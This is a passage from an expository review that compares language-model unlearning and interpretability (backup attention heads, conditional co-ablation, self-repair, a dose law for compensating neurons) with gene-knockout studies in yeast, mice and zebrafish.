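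MMLU scores fell by about one point or less in all four cases, but this is weak evidence that general ability was preserved. Mushtaq and colleagues stopped training before accuracy on five MMLU subjects had fallen by 3%, so the procedure kept the loss small.

In Mistral's early layers, the safety direction overlapped with examples from all the other domains, while the cybersecurity direction overlapped mainly with safety. These overlaps match how far the changes spread for each target, but two targets are too few to establish a relation between overlap and spread. Safety is also a broad category, so its training examples may have included requests close to the other domains. Ordinary fine-tuning on harmful answers caused similar changes, so the problem isn't specific to unlearning.

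### What a standard test panel would contain

The mouse consortium takes about 153 measurements per animal and uses the same protocols for every gene. By contrast, most unlearning studies report overall scores or a few tests chosen for that study, according to Su and colleagues. The results above suggest what a similar set of tests for language models would need.

A broad survey of side effects in a language model would test knowledge at several distances from the removed concept. It would use both perplexity and written answers, because multiple-choice scores can stay high when these get much worse. It would also test how often the model refuses harmful and harmless requests in several domains, whether it answers truthfully, and whether it can follow simple instructions. Like the mouse surveys, it would count any difference from normal, including improvements.

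Each method would need several runs. The consortium generally tests 14 mutant mice per gene, but many unlearning results come from one run. Ataee and Triantafillou's error ranges come from testing the same unlearned model on different samples of text, so they don't show how much the results would vary if the unlearning were repeated. That variation may be large. When the target was books, two runs of Adaptive-RMU, a variant of RMU, differed only in a small amount of added noise, but one shifted Zephyr by 0.3% on the forget set and the other by 26.3%.

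A control run would help separate the effect of removing the target from the effect of the procedure. It could use the same method and settings on a harmless forget set about an unrelated topic. If refusals or truthfulness changed just as much, the hazardous material would not be the cause.

A large panel of tests also needs a strict significance threshold. With 153 independent tests at the usual 5% level, about eight would appear to show an effect even if unlearning had changed nothing. The consortium's threshold of 0.0001 avoids most of these false positives. Models have an advantage over knockout mice because researchers can give a model the same questions before and after editing it, but they can't compare a mouse with and without a gene it has lacked since conception.

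A fixed panel would still miss some damage. When Ko and colleagues trained an unlearned model on the questions it had failed, its answers to them improved, but a new search found others it failed. A useful panel would therefore keep its questions out of the retain set and add a new search for each edited model. It would also need an agreed list of abilities to cover. Mouse researchers can organise their tests by body system, but language models have no equivalent set of parts, so the number of affected abilities would depend heavily on how the panel divides them.

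## Redundancy, and why some removals appear to do nothing

A removal with no measured effect is hard to interpret, because the tests may not have depended on the removed part, or another part may have compensated for its loss. Geneticists can distinguish these cases in yeast by growing the mutant in harsher conditions or by deleting a second gene.

### Genes that yeast can lose

Giaever, Chu and colleagues deleted 5,916 genes of baker's yeast, about 96% of those then known, one at a time (*Functional profiling of the Saccharomyces cerevisiae genome*, 2002). Only 1,105 of the deletions (18.7%) killed cells in rich medium, which supplies sugar and many ready-made nutrients. About 15% of the surviving strains grew slowly. The other deletions, roughly 70% of the total, had no visible effect on growth.

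Some deletions appear to do nothing partly because yeast cells need fewer of their genes to grow in rich medium. For example, yeast doesn't need its genes for making the amino acid lysine if the medium contains lysine. *The chemical genomic portrait of yeast* (2008) describes 1,144 growth tests on the deletion strains under chemical and environmental stress, and reports that 97% of the deletions measurably affected growth. *The Yeast Deletion Collection* (Giaever and Nislow, 2014) concludes from earlier work that essential genes form a spectrum and that a gene's place on it depends on the conditions.

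Some genes also have a backup in a paralogue, a gene that arose as a copy of another gene in the same genome and may still do similar work. Giaever and colleagues found a related yeast gene for 8.5% of the dispensable genes but 1% of the essential ones. Turco and colleagues compared the tenth of genes whose deletion most often had strong effects with the tenth whose deletion least often did. The odds of lacking a paralogue were 2.9 times as high in the first group.

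The deletion collection probably understates the role of gene copies, because Giaever and colleagues left out 96 genes that were too similar to others to target separately, including those for the cell's main sodium pumps. But more than nine in ten dispensable genes had no close relative, so copies can't be the main explanation. *Feature Identification of Compensatory Gene Pairs without Sequence Homology in Yeast* (2012) also describes their overall contribution as "rather small". Unrelated genes can compensate for each other's loss when they lie on alternative pathways to the same result, which *The Cellular Robustness by Genetic Redundancy in Budding Yeast* (2010) compares to the branches of a parallel electric circuit.

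### Harmless apart, fatal together

To find genes that cover for each other, geneticists delete two at once. Two deletions are synthetically lethal if the cell survives either one alone but dies when it has both. More generally, researchers compare the double mutant with a prediction from the single mutants. As Usaj, Tan and colleagues (2017), in *TheCellMap.org*, explain, the usual prediction for yeast is that the two effects multiply:

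$$\varepsilon = f_{ab} - f_a f_b$$

Here $f$ is a mutant's fitness relative to normal yeast, measured in practice by colony size. If one deletion reduces growth to 0.9 and another to 0.8, the double mutant should grow at 0.72. If it grows at only 0.30, then $\varepsilon = -0.42$, a negative interaction. A positive interaction means the double mutant does better than predicted. This can happen when two genes code for parts of the same protein complex, since deleting either one already breaks the complex.

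For *A global genetic interaction network maps a wiring diagram of cellular function* (2016), Costanzo, VanderSluis and colleagues built about 23 million double mutants covering some 90% of yeast genes. They found about 550,000 negative and 350,000 positive interactions. The average gene had around 100 negative interactions, or 2% of the partners tested. Essential genes had about five times as many interactions as dispensable ones. Since a cell can't survive without an essential gene, the researchers weakened these genes instead of deleting them.

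Testing pairs can still miss redundancy, because if three genes can each do a job, deleting any two leaves one that works. Costanzo and colleagues found relatively few interactions for one large family of transport proteins, and they attribute this to the family's extensive redundancy.

A backup may also do a different job until the cell needs it. The yeast proteins Hst1p and Sir2p are paralogues that normally work on different genes. Hickman and Rusche (2007), in *Substitution as a Mechanism for Genetic Robustness*, found that Sir2p helps silence Hst1p's target genes only when Hst1p is absent. Studying Sir2p in normal cells would not reveal this role.

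### Eleven heads that choose a name

The best-documented backups in a language model are in GPT-2 small, which has 124 million parameters and 144 attention heads. Given "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", it should continue with "Mary". *Interpretability in the Wild* (2023) described the circuit, or group of connected parts, that makes this choice. Three "name mover" heads do most of the final step, and eight others act as their backups.

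In *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026), Gong, Lu and colleagues measured the effect of removing these heads. The model gives every possible next token a score, called a logit, and the margin is the logit of the right name minus that of the other name. The margin averages 2.57 in the intact model. The table shows how far it falls when the heads' outputs are set to zero.

| Heads removed | Sum of the separate effects | Effect of removing them together | Ratio |
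|---|---|---|---|
| 3 primary heads | 0.30 | 0.28 | 0.9 |
| 8 backup heads | 0.37 | 0.30 | 0.8 |
| All 11 | 0.67 | 1.30 | 1.9 |

Removing the three primary heads reduces the model's margin by only about a tenth, and removing the eight backups reduces it by about the same amount. Removing all eleven reduces it by almost twice the sum of the two separate reductions. For random sets of heads of the same size, the combined reduction is close to the sum.

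The interaction between two parts $a$ and $b$ is the damage from removing both, minus the damage from removing each alone:

$$I = d_{ab} - d_a - d_b$$

Treating the primaries as one part and the backups as another gives $I = 1.30 - 0.28 - 0.30 = 0.72$. A positive $I$ means that removing both parts together does more damage than the sum of the damage from removing each alone.

This is the geneticists' epistasis on a logarithmic scale. If damage is $d = -\log f$, then

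$$I = -\log\frac{f_{ab}}{f_a f_b}$$

which is zero exactly when $\varepsilon$ is zero and otherwise has the opposite sign. The logarithm comes naturally here because a difference between two logits is the logarithm of the odds. A margin of 2.57 means odds of about 13 to 1 in favour of the right name. Removing the primaries leaves 76% of those odds, and removing the backups leaves 74%. If the effects multiplied, 56% would remain after removing both groups, but only 27% does. In the yeast formula, $\varepsilon$ is about $-0.29$.

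With all eleven heads in the two groups removed, the margin is still 1.27, about half its original size, and the model still gets 71% of the names right. The pair of groups is therefore not synthetically lethal, and some of the ability must lie outside the heads that researchers have labelled.

The eight backups also do only part of the covering. Gong and colleagues calculated how much each head adds directly to the margin.

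| Heads | Intact model | After removing the primaries |
|---|---|---|
| 3 primary heads | +2.52 | 0 |
| 8 backup heads | +0.57 | +1.68 |
| 133 other heads | −0.77 | +0.39 |

The backups' contribution rose by 1.11, and that of the other heads by 1.17. At least one of the others is a "negative name mover", which normally lowers the right name's score, so a weakening of that effect may explain part of their change. Gong and colleagues then removed the primaries while holding the eight backups at their original outputs, so that they could not respond. The margin fell by a further 0.57. The backups' response therefore offsets part of the loss, although these heads already contributed something before the removal.

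### Why a dormant backup is invisible

Researchers often look for important parts by removing them one at a time or by using gradients, which estimate how the output would change if a part's activation changed slightly. Gong and colleagues prove that neither approach can always identify a backup. They use a simple example in which the output is

$$z = z_{\text{base}} + \left[q + (1-q)\,a_b\right] w$$

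Here $w$ is the contribution that matters, such as support for the right name, $q$ is 1 if the primary part is present and 0 if it is absent, and $a_b$ is the backup's activation, normally 1. When the primary part is present, the bracket equals 1 whatever the value of $a_b$, so removing the backup changes nothing and the gradient with respect to $a_b$ is zero. An irrelevant part would give the same two results. When the primary part is absent, the bracket equals $a_b$, so removing the backup eliminates the whole contribution.

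The proof covers scores computed only from a part's own activation, gradient and single-removal effect in the intact model. A score based on comparisons between parts, or on what a head attends to, could still identify the backup.

### Conditional co-ablation, step by step

Gong and colleagues' method, conditional co-ablation, measures every candidate twice, with and without the primary parts present. The researcher has to name the primary set $S$ in advance. For GPT-2 small, $S$ is the three primary heads, which leaves 141 candidates.

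1. Run the intact model on 96 prompts and record its logits, $z_0$, at the point where it must give the name.
2. Remove one candidate head $u$ and record the change in the logits, $\delta_u = z_0 - z_u$. Repeat for every candidate.
3. Remove the whole primary set and record the new logits, $z_S$.
4. With the primary set still missing, remove each candidate as well and record the further change, $\delta_{u|S} = z_S - z_{S \cup u}$.
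5. Score each candidate by how much its effect has grown:

$$\mathrm{score}(u) = \mathcal{E}(\delta_{u|S}) - \mathcal{E}(\delta_u)$$

The function $\mathcal{E}$ turns a list of logit changes into a single size:

$$\mathcal{E}(v) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_i p_i\,(v_i - \bar v)^2\right]$$

where $p_i$ is the intact model's probability for token $i$ and $\bar v$ is the average change, weighted by those probabilities. Changes to likely tokens count most. Adding the same amount to every logit counts for nothing, because it leaves the probabilities unchanged. The formula uses no information about which name is right.

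A head scores zero if it has no effect in either state or the same effect in both. A backup scores above zero because its effect grows. The eight documented backups averaged 0.076, and the other candidates scored about zero.

The method is closely related to the interaction formula. With a single primary part $s$, the change in the candidate's effect is

$$\delta_{u|s} - \delta_u = \delta_{us} - \delta_s - \delta_u$$

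which is the interaction between $u$ and $s$, calculated for every logit instead of for one margin. With three primaries, the change adds up seven interactions: three between the candidate and one primary, three involving two primaries, and one involving all three. Conditional co-ablation measures their total without calculating each one. It needs 283 runs through the set of prompts, compared with 567 for measuring only the pairs.

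### How well it finds the backups

Gong and colleagues report accuracy as AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen backup head ranks above a randomly chosen non-backup head. Random ranking gives 0.5.

| Ranking method | AUC | Backups in the top 8 |
|---|---|---|
| Removing one head from the intact model | 0.603 | 0 |
| Best gradient method on the intact model | 0.665 | 0 |
| Effect after removing the primaries, without subtraction | 0.758 | 1 |
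| Activity that rises and falls with the primaries' | 0.93 | 3 |
| Conditional co-ablation | 0.941 | 4 |
| The same method, dividing the two effects instead of subtracting | 0.984 | 5.75 |

The last two columns are averages over four samples of prompts. Most of the improvement comes from comparing the two states. Applying this comparison to the best gradient method raised its AUC from 0.665 to 0.938.

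Even with an AUC of 0.941, the ranking has many errors near the top. Four of the eight highest-ranked heads are not documented backups, and the top 20 include about six of the eight documented backups. Some of the apparent errors may be real backups that nobody has labelled.

The score for shared activity detected these backups in the intact model, although single removals did not. Their activity varied with that of the primaries, and they attended to the right name 5.8 times as strongly as other heads did. The impossibility proof therefore describes an extreme case that these real backups did not match.

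The ranking depends on which heads are removed, not just on how much damage their removal does. Gong and colleagues tested this by searching 5,000 random sets of three heads and keeping the 16 closest to the real primaries in damage to the margin, overall change in the output, and depth in the network. Removing these sets gave an average AUC of only 0.40, compared with about 0.94 for the real set on the same new prompts. Removing just one of the three primaries also gave 0.94, but adding four irrelevant heads to the set lowered the AUC to 0.74.

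Another concern is circularity, because the original researchers identified the backups by removing the name movers. Gong and colleagues therefore defined a second set of five quiet name-moving heads using only the intact model. Three of them were documented backups. Conditional co-ablation found the new set with an AUC of 0.983, compared with 0.444 for single removals.

There is weaker evidence that the eight top-ranked heads do the same job as the documented eight. Gong and colleagues removed each group together with the primaries and compared the resulting margins. They describe the match as close, but the margins differed by 0.99 on average, only slightly less than the 1.24 for random heads. The match was better for the model's full set of next-token probabilities, where the difference was about a third of that for random heads.

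### Results on other tasks and models

The other tests have no documented backups to check against, so Gong and colleagues measured how much performance fell when they held a head at its original output after removing a primary set. They did this for four kinds of primary head and three forms of prompt. In 11 of the 12 combinations, heads with higher scores tended to contribute more to the repair, but the average rank correlation was only 0.12.

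They also tested eight models from outside the GPT-2 series, with up to 8 billion parameters. The primary set in each was its four strongest induction heads, which help a model continue a sequence that appeared earlier in the text. They then removed ten more heads and measured how well the model could continue repeated sequences. In all eight models, removing the ten heads chosen by conditional co-ablation did more damage than removing ten random ones, from 1.9 times as much in Pythia-160M to 22 times in Qwen2.5-7B.

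Simpler methods did about as well as conditional co-ablation. Averaged over model families, the damage was 6.7 times the random level for conditional co-ablation, 6.9 times for the best gradient method and 4.2 times for single removals. In Llama-3.1-8B, single removals found more damaging heads than conditional co-ablation did.

This result does not show that the other models have dormant backups, because removing a head that already mattered in the intact model would also do a lot of damage. Gong and colleagues make the same point about GPT-2 small, where the heads whose removal harmed performance most were the worst match for the documented backups. A clearer test would count how many of the chosen heads had little effect when removed alone but a large effect when removed after the primary heads.

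### What redundancy means for erasing a concept

A part of a model can be important even if removing it changes little. The three primary heads of GPT-2 small directly supply 2.52 of a margin of 2.57, yet removing them leaves 89% of the margin. Their large contributions also don't show that the ability is located in one place. A developer who used those figures to choose what to delete would pick the right heads but wouldn't remove the ability.

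The same problem can affect erasure methods, such as SalUn, that select in advance which weights to change. If a method ranks weights using only the original model, those that serve a fully dormant backup would rank near the bottom, and training would not change them.

Continued training could partly solve the problem of backup routes. Suppose ESD, the negative-guidance method, weakens the main route a model uses to draw a horse, and a backup takes over. The model would still draw horses, so later updates could weaken the backup too. UCE calculates its new attention matrices once, from the original weights, so it has no later step that could do the same. RECE repeats such edits against text vectors that still produce the target, and it erased targets more thoroughly than UCE did in the comparison of thirteen methods. This result is consistent with backup routes inside the model, but RECE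 may instead have covered more ways of asking for the target.

Choosing parts by their activity has a different weakness, because an active part may not be necessary. Giaever and colleagues found that when yeast grew on the sugar galactose, fewer than 7% of the genes that became more active were needed for the best growth. In salty medium, the figure was below 1%. Similarly, a sparse autoencoder feature that is active in every picture of a horse may not be necessary for drawing one.

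Redundancy can also hide damage to abilities that the developer wants to keep. If erasing horses destroys one of two routes to a donkey, the model will still draw donkeys and pass the test. Erasing zebras later might destroy the other route. Each edit would look harmless alone, as with a synthetically lethal pair of genes. A developer could check for this by making the two edits separately and together, and calculating $I$ from the damage to the model's ability to draw donkeys. As with yeast, testing pairs of edits could miss an ability that has three routes.

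The comparison with genes has limits. Paralogues begin as copies, whereas training produces backup heads without any known copying step. Costanzo and colleagues tested most pairs of yeast genes, while the documented backups in language models come from one task in one small model. Gong and colleagues worked mainly with attention heads, so it is unclear how often there are backups for MLP neurons, which hold much of what unlearning methods edit.

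Gong and colleagues tested only language models, so it is also unknown whether diffusion models have similar backups. Self-attention layers help draw a car even when the prompt doesn't name one, which hints that diffusion models may have backups. But this shows only that several kinds of layer contribute, not that one takes over when another is missing.

To find out, researchers could adapt the method by removing the cross-attention heads that contribute most to horses, then measuring how much more each remaining part affects the predicted noise. They would need to give the intact and altered networks the same partly denoised image at each step. Otherwise, small differences would build up over the 50 steps, and a part could appear to gain importance only because the two networks had received different images.

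## How organisms and models compensate for a lost part

An organism may fail to compensate for a lost gene even when it has another gene that could do the same job. Zebrafish that lose the gene *smyd1b* develop muscle disease. Extra activity of a related gene, *smyd1a*, can prevent the disease, but the fish don't increase that activity themselves. *On Zebrafish Disease Models and Matters of the Heart* points out that this is redundancy without compensation. Compensation requires a mechanism that links the loss of one gene to a change in another. Geneticists have traced one such mechanism in detail, but the mechanism in language models is still disputed.

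### Disabling one gene in two ways

Knocking down the gene *egfl7* damages a zebrafish's blood vessels, but knocking it out mostly does not. *Genetic compensation induced by deleterious mutations but not gene knockdowns* (2015) shows that the knockdown damage comes mainly from losing the Egfl7 protein, not from toxicity of the synthetic strand used for the knockdown. Rossi, Kontarakis and colleagues injected the strand into the offspring of parents with one mutant copy each. A quarter of such offspring have two mutant copies and so no working Egfl7 protein to lose. If the strand were toxic, these fish should have vessel defects as often as the others. Of 32 embryos with defects, only 3 had two mutant copies, where chance would give 8. At half the dose, only 1 of 42 did. A second kind of knockdown, which blocks the copying of the gene into RNA, also damaged the vessels.

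Rossi and colleagues then compared more than 6,000 proteins in mutant and normal embryos. Only one, Emilin3a, differed significantly. It shares a functional region with Egfl7 and was more than five times as abundant in the mutants, but it did not rise significantly after a knockdown. When the researchers injected RNA for Emilin2 or Emilin3 into knockdown embryos, a significant share of them did not develop the circulation defects, so these proteins can perform at least some of Egfl7's functions.

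Fish with a mutation in a second gene, *vegfaa*, raised the activity of its relative *vegfab*. Knockdown fish did not, and neither did fish in which the researchers blocked the Vegfaa protein, so losing the protein's function was evidently not the trigger. *Genetic compensation triggered by actin mutation prevents the muscle damage* later reported the same difference between mutants and knockdown fish for a muscle gene, *actc1b*.

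### Decaying RNA as the trigger

Cells destroy faulty RNA, including RNA with a stop signal too early in its sequence. El-Brolosy, Kontarakis and colleagues (2019), in *Genetic compensation triggered by mutant mRNA degradation*, showed that this destruction triggers compensation, in which a related gene becomes more active. They studied six zebrafish genes and four mouse genes whose mutants show this effect.

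When mutants received working RNA for the lost gene, which supplied the missing protein, the related genes stayed just as active. Two mutations with early stop signals left the RNA nearly intact, and in those fish the related genes did not respond. Disabling *upf1*, a gene that cells need for this kind of decay, slowed the decay and abolished the response. Cells quickly destroy RNA that lacks its protective cap, and injecting such RNA into normal embryos also produced the response. The same RNA with an added sequence that resists destruction had no effect.

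If RNA decay triggers compensation, a mutant that makes no RNA from the gene should not compensate. El-Brolosy and colleagues deleted whole genes, or the stretches where copying into RNA starts, and related genes mostly did not become more active. These mutants also had more severe defects. Fish without any of the *egfl7* gene had pronounced vessel defects, although the activity of their *emilin* genes still rose a little. A small mutation that disables the protein can do less harm than deleting the gene, because it leaves the RNA whose decay triggers compensation.

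The response is also more common in genes whose sequence resembles that of the lost gene. In three kinds of mutant mouse cell, at least half of these genes became more active, compared with at most 21% of the others. Geneticists call this form of compensation transcriptional adaptation.

### How the signal reaches related genes

The faulty RNA decays outside the cell nucleus, but the genes that respond are inside it. El-Brolosy, Oak and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanisms linking cytoplasmic decay of translation-defective mRNA to transcriptional adaptation*, looked for what connects the two. In mouse cells with a mutant *Actg1* gene, the related gene *Actg2* becomes more active. The researchers knocked out other genes in these cells, one at a time across the genome. Among proteins that bind RNA, ILF3 had the largest effect. Without it, *Actg2* activity fell in the mutant cells but not in normal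 ones. The faulty RNA still decayed as before, so ILF3 must act after the decay.

To find which part of the *Actg1* RNA raises *Actg2*, researchers inserted overlapping pieces of its sequence into cells. The effective pieces all shared a stretch of 75 nucleotides, the letters of the RNA sequence. A short RNA with just this stretch raised *Actg2* in normal cells, provided that ILF3 was present. A 20-nucleotide part of the stretch matches *Actg2* perfectly, and a few changes there abolished the effect.

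Their working model is that ILF3 binds fragments of the decaying RNA and carries them into the nucleus. There the fragments pair with antisense RNA, which cells copy from the opposite strand of the related gene's DNA. This brings ILF3 to the gene, where it recruits other proteins that increase copying. In direct support of the last step, *Actg2* became more active without any mutation when the researchers used an engineered protein to bring ILF3 to the gene's antisense RNA. The model doesn't yet explain why one 187-nucleotide stretch from another gene worked in the first test but failed as a separate RNA.

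El-Brolosy and colleagues also compared knockouts of 84 human genes with knockdowns of the same genes. They found 754 candidate pairs in which one gene's expression rose markedly more when the other gene was knocked out than when it was knocked down. They followed up only five of these pairs, from two knocked-out genes, and confirmed all five.

### How common the response is

Mellis, Melzer and colleagues (2024), in *Prevalence of and gene regulatory constraints on transcriptional adaptation in single cells*, searched published data on mouse and human cells for signs of transcriptional adaptation. They examined 74 knocked-out genes and found that for 16 of them (22%), more of the gene's paralogues became active than expected among random genes.

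That figure could be too low or too high. The data included three of the mouse genes from the 2019 experiments, and all three showed some rise in paralogue expression, but only one passed the test. On the other hand, Mellis and colleagues compared knockouts only with untreated controls, not with knockdowns or RNA-less mutants, so they could not tell whether decaying RNA or the loss of the protein caused a rise.

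They also found no relation between a paralogue's overall similarity to the lost gene and how much its expression rose. This may not conflict with the earlier work, because a perfect match of 20 nucleotides, like the one between *Actg1* and *Actg2*, would hardly change a similarity percentage calculated over the whole RNA.

The rise in a paralogue's activity seems to protect the cell. Some of the knocked-out genes control other genes, and Mellis and colleagues looked at genes that a lost gene and its paralogue both control. When the paralogue's activity had risen, 10.2% of these shared targets changed their activity, compared with 34.1% when it had not. The 10.2% figure comes from only four pairs of genes.

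Researchers do not always find compensation. *Knockout, Knockdown, and the Schrödinger Paradox*, a review of zebrafish work, mentions compensation that appeared in older fish but not in younger mutants. Mellis and colleagues cite studies that found no such response in yeast. El-Brolosy and Stainier listed ten genes whose knockouts and knockdowns have different effects, but could name a likely compensating gene for only two. Toxic knockdown reagents may well explain some of the other eight.

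### Compensation for a lost function

Loss of a protein can also cause compensation directly. In mice, the protein RPL22 normally represses *Rpl22l1*, the gene for a closely related protein. Mice without RPL22 make more of this related protein, and their protein synthesis remains normal. A knockdown should trigger this kind of feedback just as a knockout does, which gives a simple way to recognise it. El-Brolosy and Stainier describe two human genes, *RBL2* and *HDAC1*, that behave this way.

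DeLuna, Springer and colleagues (2010), in *Need-Based Up-Regulation of Protein Levels*, studied pairs of duplicate genes in yeast by deleting one gene from each pair. Cells made more protein from the remaining gene only under growth conditions in which they needed the pair's activity to survive. By contrast, transcriptional adaptation continues even when experimenters restore the missing protein and the cell no longer needs a replacement.

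### Self-repair in language models

McGrath and colleagues (2023) removed whole layers from Chinchilla 7B, a language model, and found that later layers partly compensated, which they called the Hydra effect. But removing a layer is a drastic change, and they tested the model only on a data set of factual statements. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, removed single attention heads instead and tested the models on ordinary text.

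They first worked out each head's direct effect (DE), which is what its output adds to the logit of the correct next token, leaving aside any influence on later parts. If no later part responded to an ablation, the logit would change by exactly as much as the direct effect. Self-repair is the difference:

$$\text{self-repair} = \Delta\text{logit} - \Delta\text{DE}$$

Suppose a head adds 0.5 to the correct logit, and removing it lowers that logit by only 0.2. Then self-repair is $-0.2 - (-0.5) = 0.3$.

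Rushing and Nanda ran Pythia-1B on a million tokens and replaced each attention head's output with its output on an unrelated text, a method called resample ablation. They found self-repair in many heads, mostly in later layers, and in models of several sizes and families. The repair was rarely complete and varied widely between tokens. For the same head, it could be almost zero on one token and exceed the head's direct effect on another, so that removing the head improved the prediction. For some heads with large direct effects, the change in the logit had no clear relation to the direct effect. They concluded that self-repair is unlikely to have a single explanation.

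Part of it, possibly 30%, is a by-product of normalisation. Before a model calculates its logits, it divides the residual stream by a number $S$ that is proportional to the stream's overall size. Removing a head usually makes the stream smaller, so the new divisor $S'$ is smaller too and everything that remains counts for more. If nothing else responds, the logit changes by

$$\Delta\text{logit} = \left(\frac{S}{S'} - 1\right)\text{logit} + \frac{S}{S'}\,\Delta\text{DE}$$

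The first term can be large because it multiplies the whole logit. For example, if the correct logit is 15, the head's direct effect is 0.5, and the ratio $S/S'$ is only 1.02, then the first term is $+0.30$ and the second is $-0.51$, so the logit falls by 0.21. Rescaling alone produced nearly all the repair in the earlier example, without any other part of the model taking over the head's function.

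The amount of rescaling depends on what replaces the head's output. Rushing and Nanda tested one head in Pythia-160M on the tokens where it mattered most. The ratio was above 1 on 91% of these tokens with resample ablation, 99% when they replaced the head's output with its average (mean ablation), and 100% when they replaced it with zeros (zero ablation).

Some neurons in the MLP layers normally cancel part of what earlier attention heads have written to the residual stream, and they cancel less when a head is missing. Only a few neurons do this on any one prompt, and they vary from prompt to prompt.

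### Placing ablations on one scale

Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) argue in *Every Ablation Is a Dose* that these cancelling neurons alone explain self-repair. In their view, the neurons already oppose a part's signal in the intact model. Ablating that part removes the signal they oppose, and nothing new switches on.

Ahmad and colleagues asked four models of 7 to 9 billion parameters whether simple statements were true or false. Each statement had a partner that differed only in the fact asserted, so one was true and the other false. They measured the margin, which is the average logit of the right answer's tokens minus that of the wrong answer's. In each model, one or two MLP neurons, which they call the core, accounted for much of this margin. Replacing the core's activations with those from the partner statement removed 53% to 57% of it.

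An ablation replaces the core's activation with some other value $v$. To put all such replacements on one scale, take a neuron's activations on the two partners, and let $m$ be their midpoint and $\Delta$ the partner's value minus the original. The dose is

$$\lambda(v) = \frac{2(m - v)}{\Delta}$$

A dose of $+1$ leaves the neuron's value unchanged. A dose of $-1$ gives it the partner's value, and a dose of 0 sets it to the midpoint between the two, where it carries no information about which statement is true.

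Suppose a neuron's activation is 5 on a true statement and 1 on its false partner. The midpoint is 3 and $\Delta$ is $-4$. Setting the neuron to zero gives a dose of $2 \times 3/(-4) = -1.5$, which removes the signal for "true" and inserts a stronger signal for "false" than the false statement produces. For a pair with activations of 3.5 and 2.5, zero ablation gives a dose of $-6$. Setting the neuron to its average over a balanced set of statements gives a dose near 0 on average, but the dose still varies from pair to pair. With resample ablation, the dose depends on which text supplies the replacement.

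### The dose law, with an example

Ahmad and colleagues next chose 81 directions in later parts of the models, 54 of them single MLP neurons. They used only the weights to pick directions that make words such as "true", "false" or "lie" more or less likely. To measure what a direction $r$ contributes at a given dose, they replaced its activation with the one it has on the partner statement, where the core had received the mirror-image dose. The contribution $E_r$ is how far the margin then falls. A negative value means the direction works against the correct answer.

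For doses between $+1$ and $-1$, they propose a straight line:

$$E_r(\lambda) = \text{own}_r + \gamma_r\lambda$$

The constant $\text{own}_r$ is what the direction contributes when the core carries no signal, so this contribution must come from elsewhere in the model. The slope $\gamma_r$ is how strongly the core's signal acts through the direction. A direction with a negative slope is a counterweight, which opposes the core's signal more strongly as that signal grows, and one with a positive slope is a relay, which passes the signal on.

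Neuron 8773 in layer 31 of Mistral-7B is a counterweight. On true statements its constant is $-0.40$ and its slope is also $-0.40$, which gives these values:

| Dose | State of the core | Contribution on the fitted line |
|---|---|---|
| +1 | Normal | −0.80 |
| +½ | Half the normal signal | −0.60 |
| 0 | No signal | −0.40 |
| −½ | Half the opposite signal | −0.20 |
| −1 | The partner's signal | −0.01 |

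In the intact model, this neuron already reduces the correct answer's margin by 0.80, compared with an average margin of about 5.8. Removing the core's signal halves this reduction. Ahmad and colleagues fitted the line to doses of $+1$, 0 and $-1$, then ran the two half doses. The measurements differed from the line by at most about 2% of the neuron's full range.

This neuron's opposition reaches zero at a dose of about $-1$, and responses generally level off beyond that dose. Many other counterweights reach zero earlier or later, and past zero they support the original answer. This support varies a lot between models. With the core at $-1$, one counterweight in Gemma-2-9B supplied 31% of the remaining margin on true statements. The corresponding neuron in Llama-3-8B supplied under 2%, and the one in Qwen2.5-7B still opposed the correct answer.

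### How well the law holds

Ahmad and colleagues report that 68 of the 81 directions follow the law, 52 as counterweights and 16 as relays. They counted a direction if its slope differed reliably from zero, which doesn't require a good fit to a straight line. With one constant for both true and false statements, the line explains only about a tenth of the variation for a few of the 68 ($R^2$ of about 0.1). Separate constants for true and false statements fit much better, with a median $R^2$ between 0.82 and 0.91 in each model. Of the 13 directions that failed, seven had slopes near zero and six narrowly missed the threshold. The ratio of counterweights to relays is weak evidence about models in general because it depends on how the researchers chose the directions.

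Across all the directions, the line explained 65% to 91% of the variation at the half doses, depending on the model. But those doses lie between the fitted ones, where almost any smooth curve would fit reasonably well. Joining neighbouring measurements gave about a quarter of the line's squared error. Ahmad and colleagues acknowledge that this test shows a smooth response but doesn't establish that it is linear. Larger doses can't establish this either, because the responses level off.

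The measurement itself also favours a straight line. It subtracts a direction's value on one statement from its value on the other, and the core's two activations always lie at equal distances on either side of the midpoint. Go back to the core neuron with activations of 5 and 1. Imagine a later neuron that pushes "true", stays silent while the core is above 3, and grows in proportion once the core falls below 3:

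| Dose | Activation on the true statement | Activation on the false partner | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| +1 | 0 | 2 | −2 |
| +½ | 0 | 1 | −1 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| −½ | 1 | 0 | +1 |
| −1 | 2 | 0 | +2 |

On a true statement, this neuron does nothing until the core has lost its signal, and then it switches on. On ordinary false statements, it is already active and opposes the correct answer. The differences form a perfect line in $E$ with the slope of a counterweight, but a straight line can't rule out switching on any one statement. Plotting the neuron's activation separately for true and false statements would show the bend where it switches on.

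Ahmad and colleagues also argue from the weights. The more closely the vector that the core writes matches the vector that a later direction reads, the steeper that direction's slope tends to be, with rank correlations from 0.55 to 0.82 in the four models. This correlation makes it unlikely that the slopes are an accident of the experiment. It is weaker evidence that the compensation was active beforehand, because a dormant backup would also need weights that respond to the part it replaces.

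### Standing opposition or a dormant backup

In the rival account, which Gong and colleagues formalised for backup heads, a part does nothing until the primary part is gone. Their simple example is compatible with a dose law. If the primary part can be partly present, at a level $q$ between 0 and 1, the backup contributes $(1-q)\,w$, where $w$ is its full contribution. This is also a straight line with a negative slope. The accounts differ in the intact model ($q=1$), where a dormant backup contributes nothing but a counterweight like the Mistral neuron already pushes against the answer.

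Evidence from GPT-2 small, the model with the documented backup heads, suggests that the parts that compensate are active from the start. Ahmad and colleagues applied doses to two name-moving heads and measured ten later heads. Seven met their criteria, all with negative slopes, and five of these are documented backups. The backups' slopes were between $-0.02$ and $-0.13$. The steepest slope, $-0.89$, belonged to a head that other researchers had already identified as suppressing whatever name the model is about to give. Much of the compensation in this circuit may therefore come from weakened suppression, which would help explain why Gong and colleagues found that heads other than the backups supplied about half of the recovery.

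A head with a negative slope can still contribute to the right answer overall. In Gong and colleagues' measurements, the eight backup heads together already helped a little in the intact model, and helped more after the primary heads were removed. In the dose law, that corresponds to a positive constant and a smaller negative slope.

Three further experiments would separate the accounts more sharply:

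- **Raise the signal above normal.** A counterweight should then oppose it more, while a backup that is already off has nothing left to turn down. Ahmad and colleagues tested no dose above $+1$.
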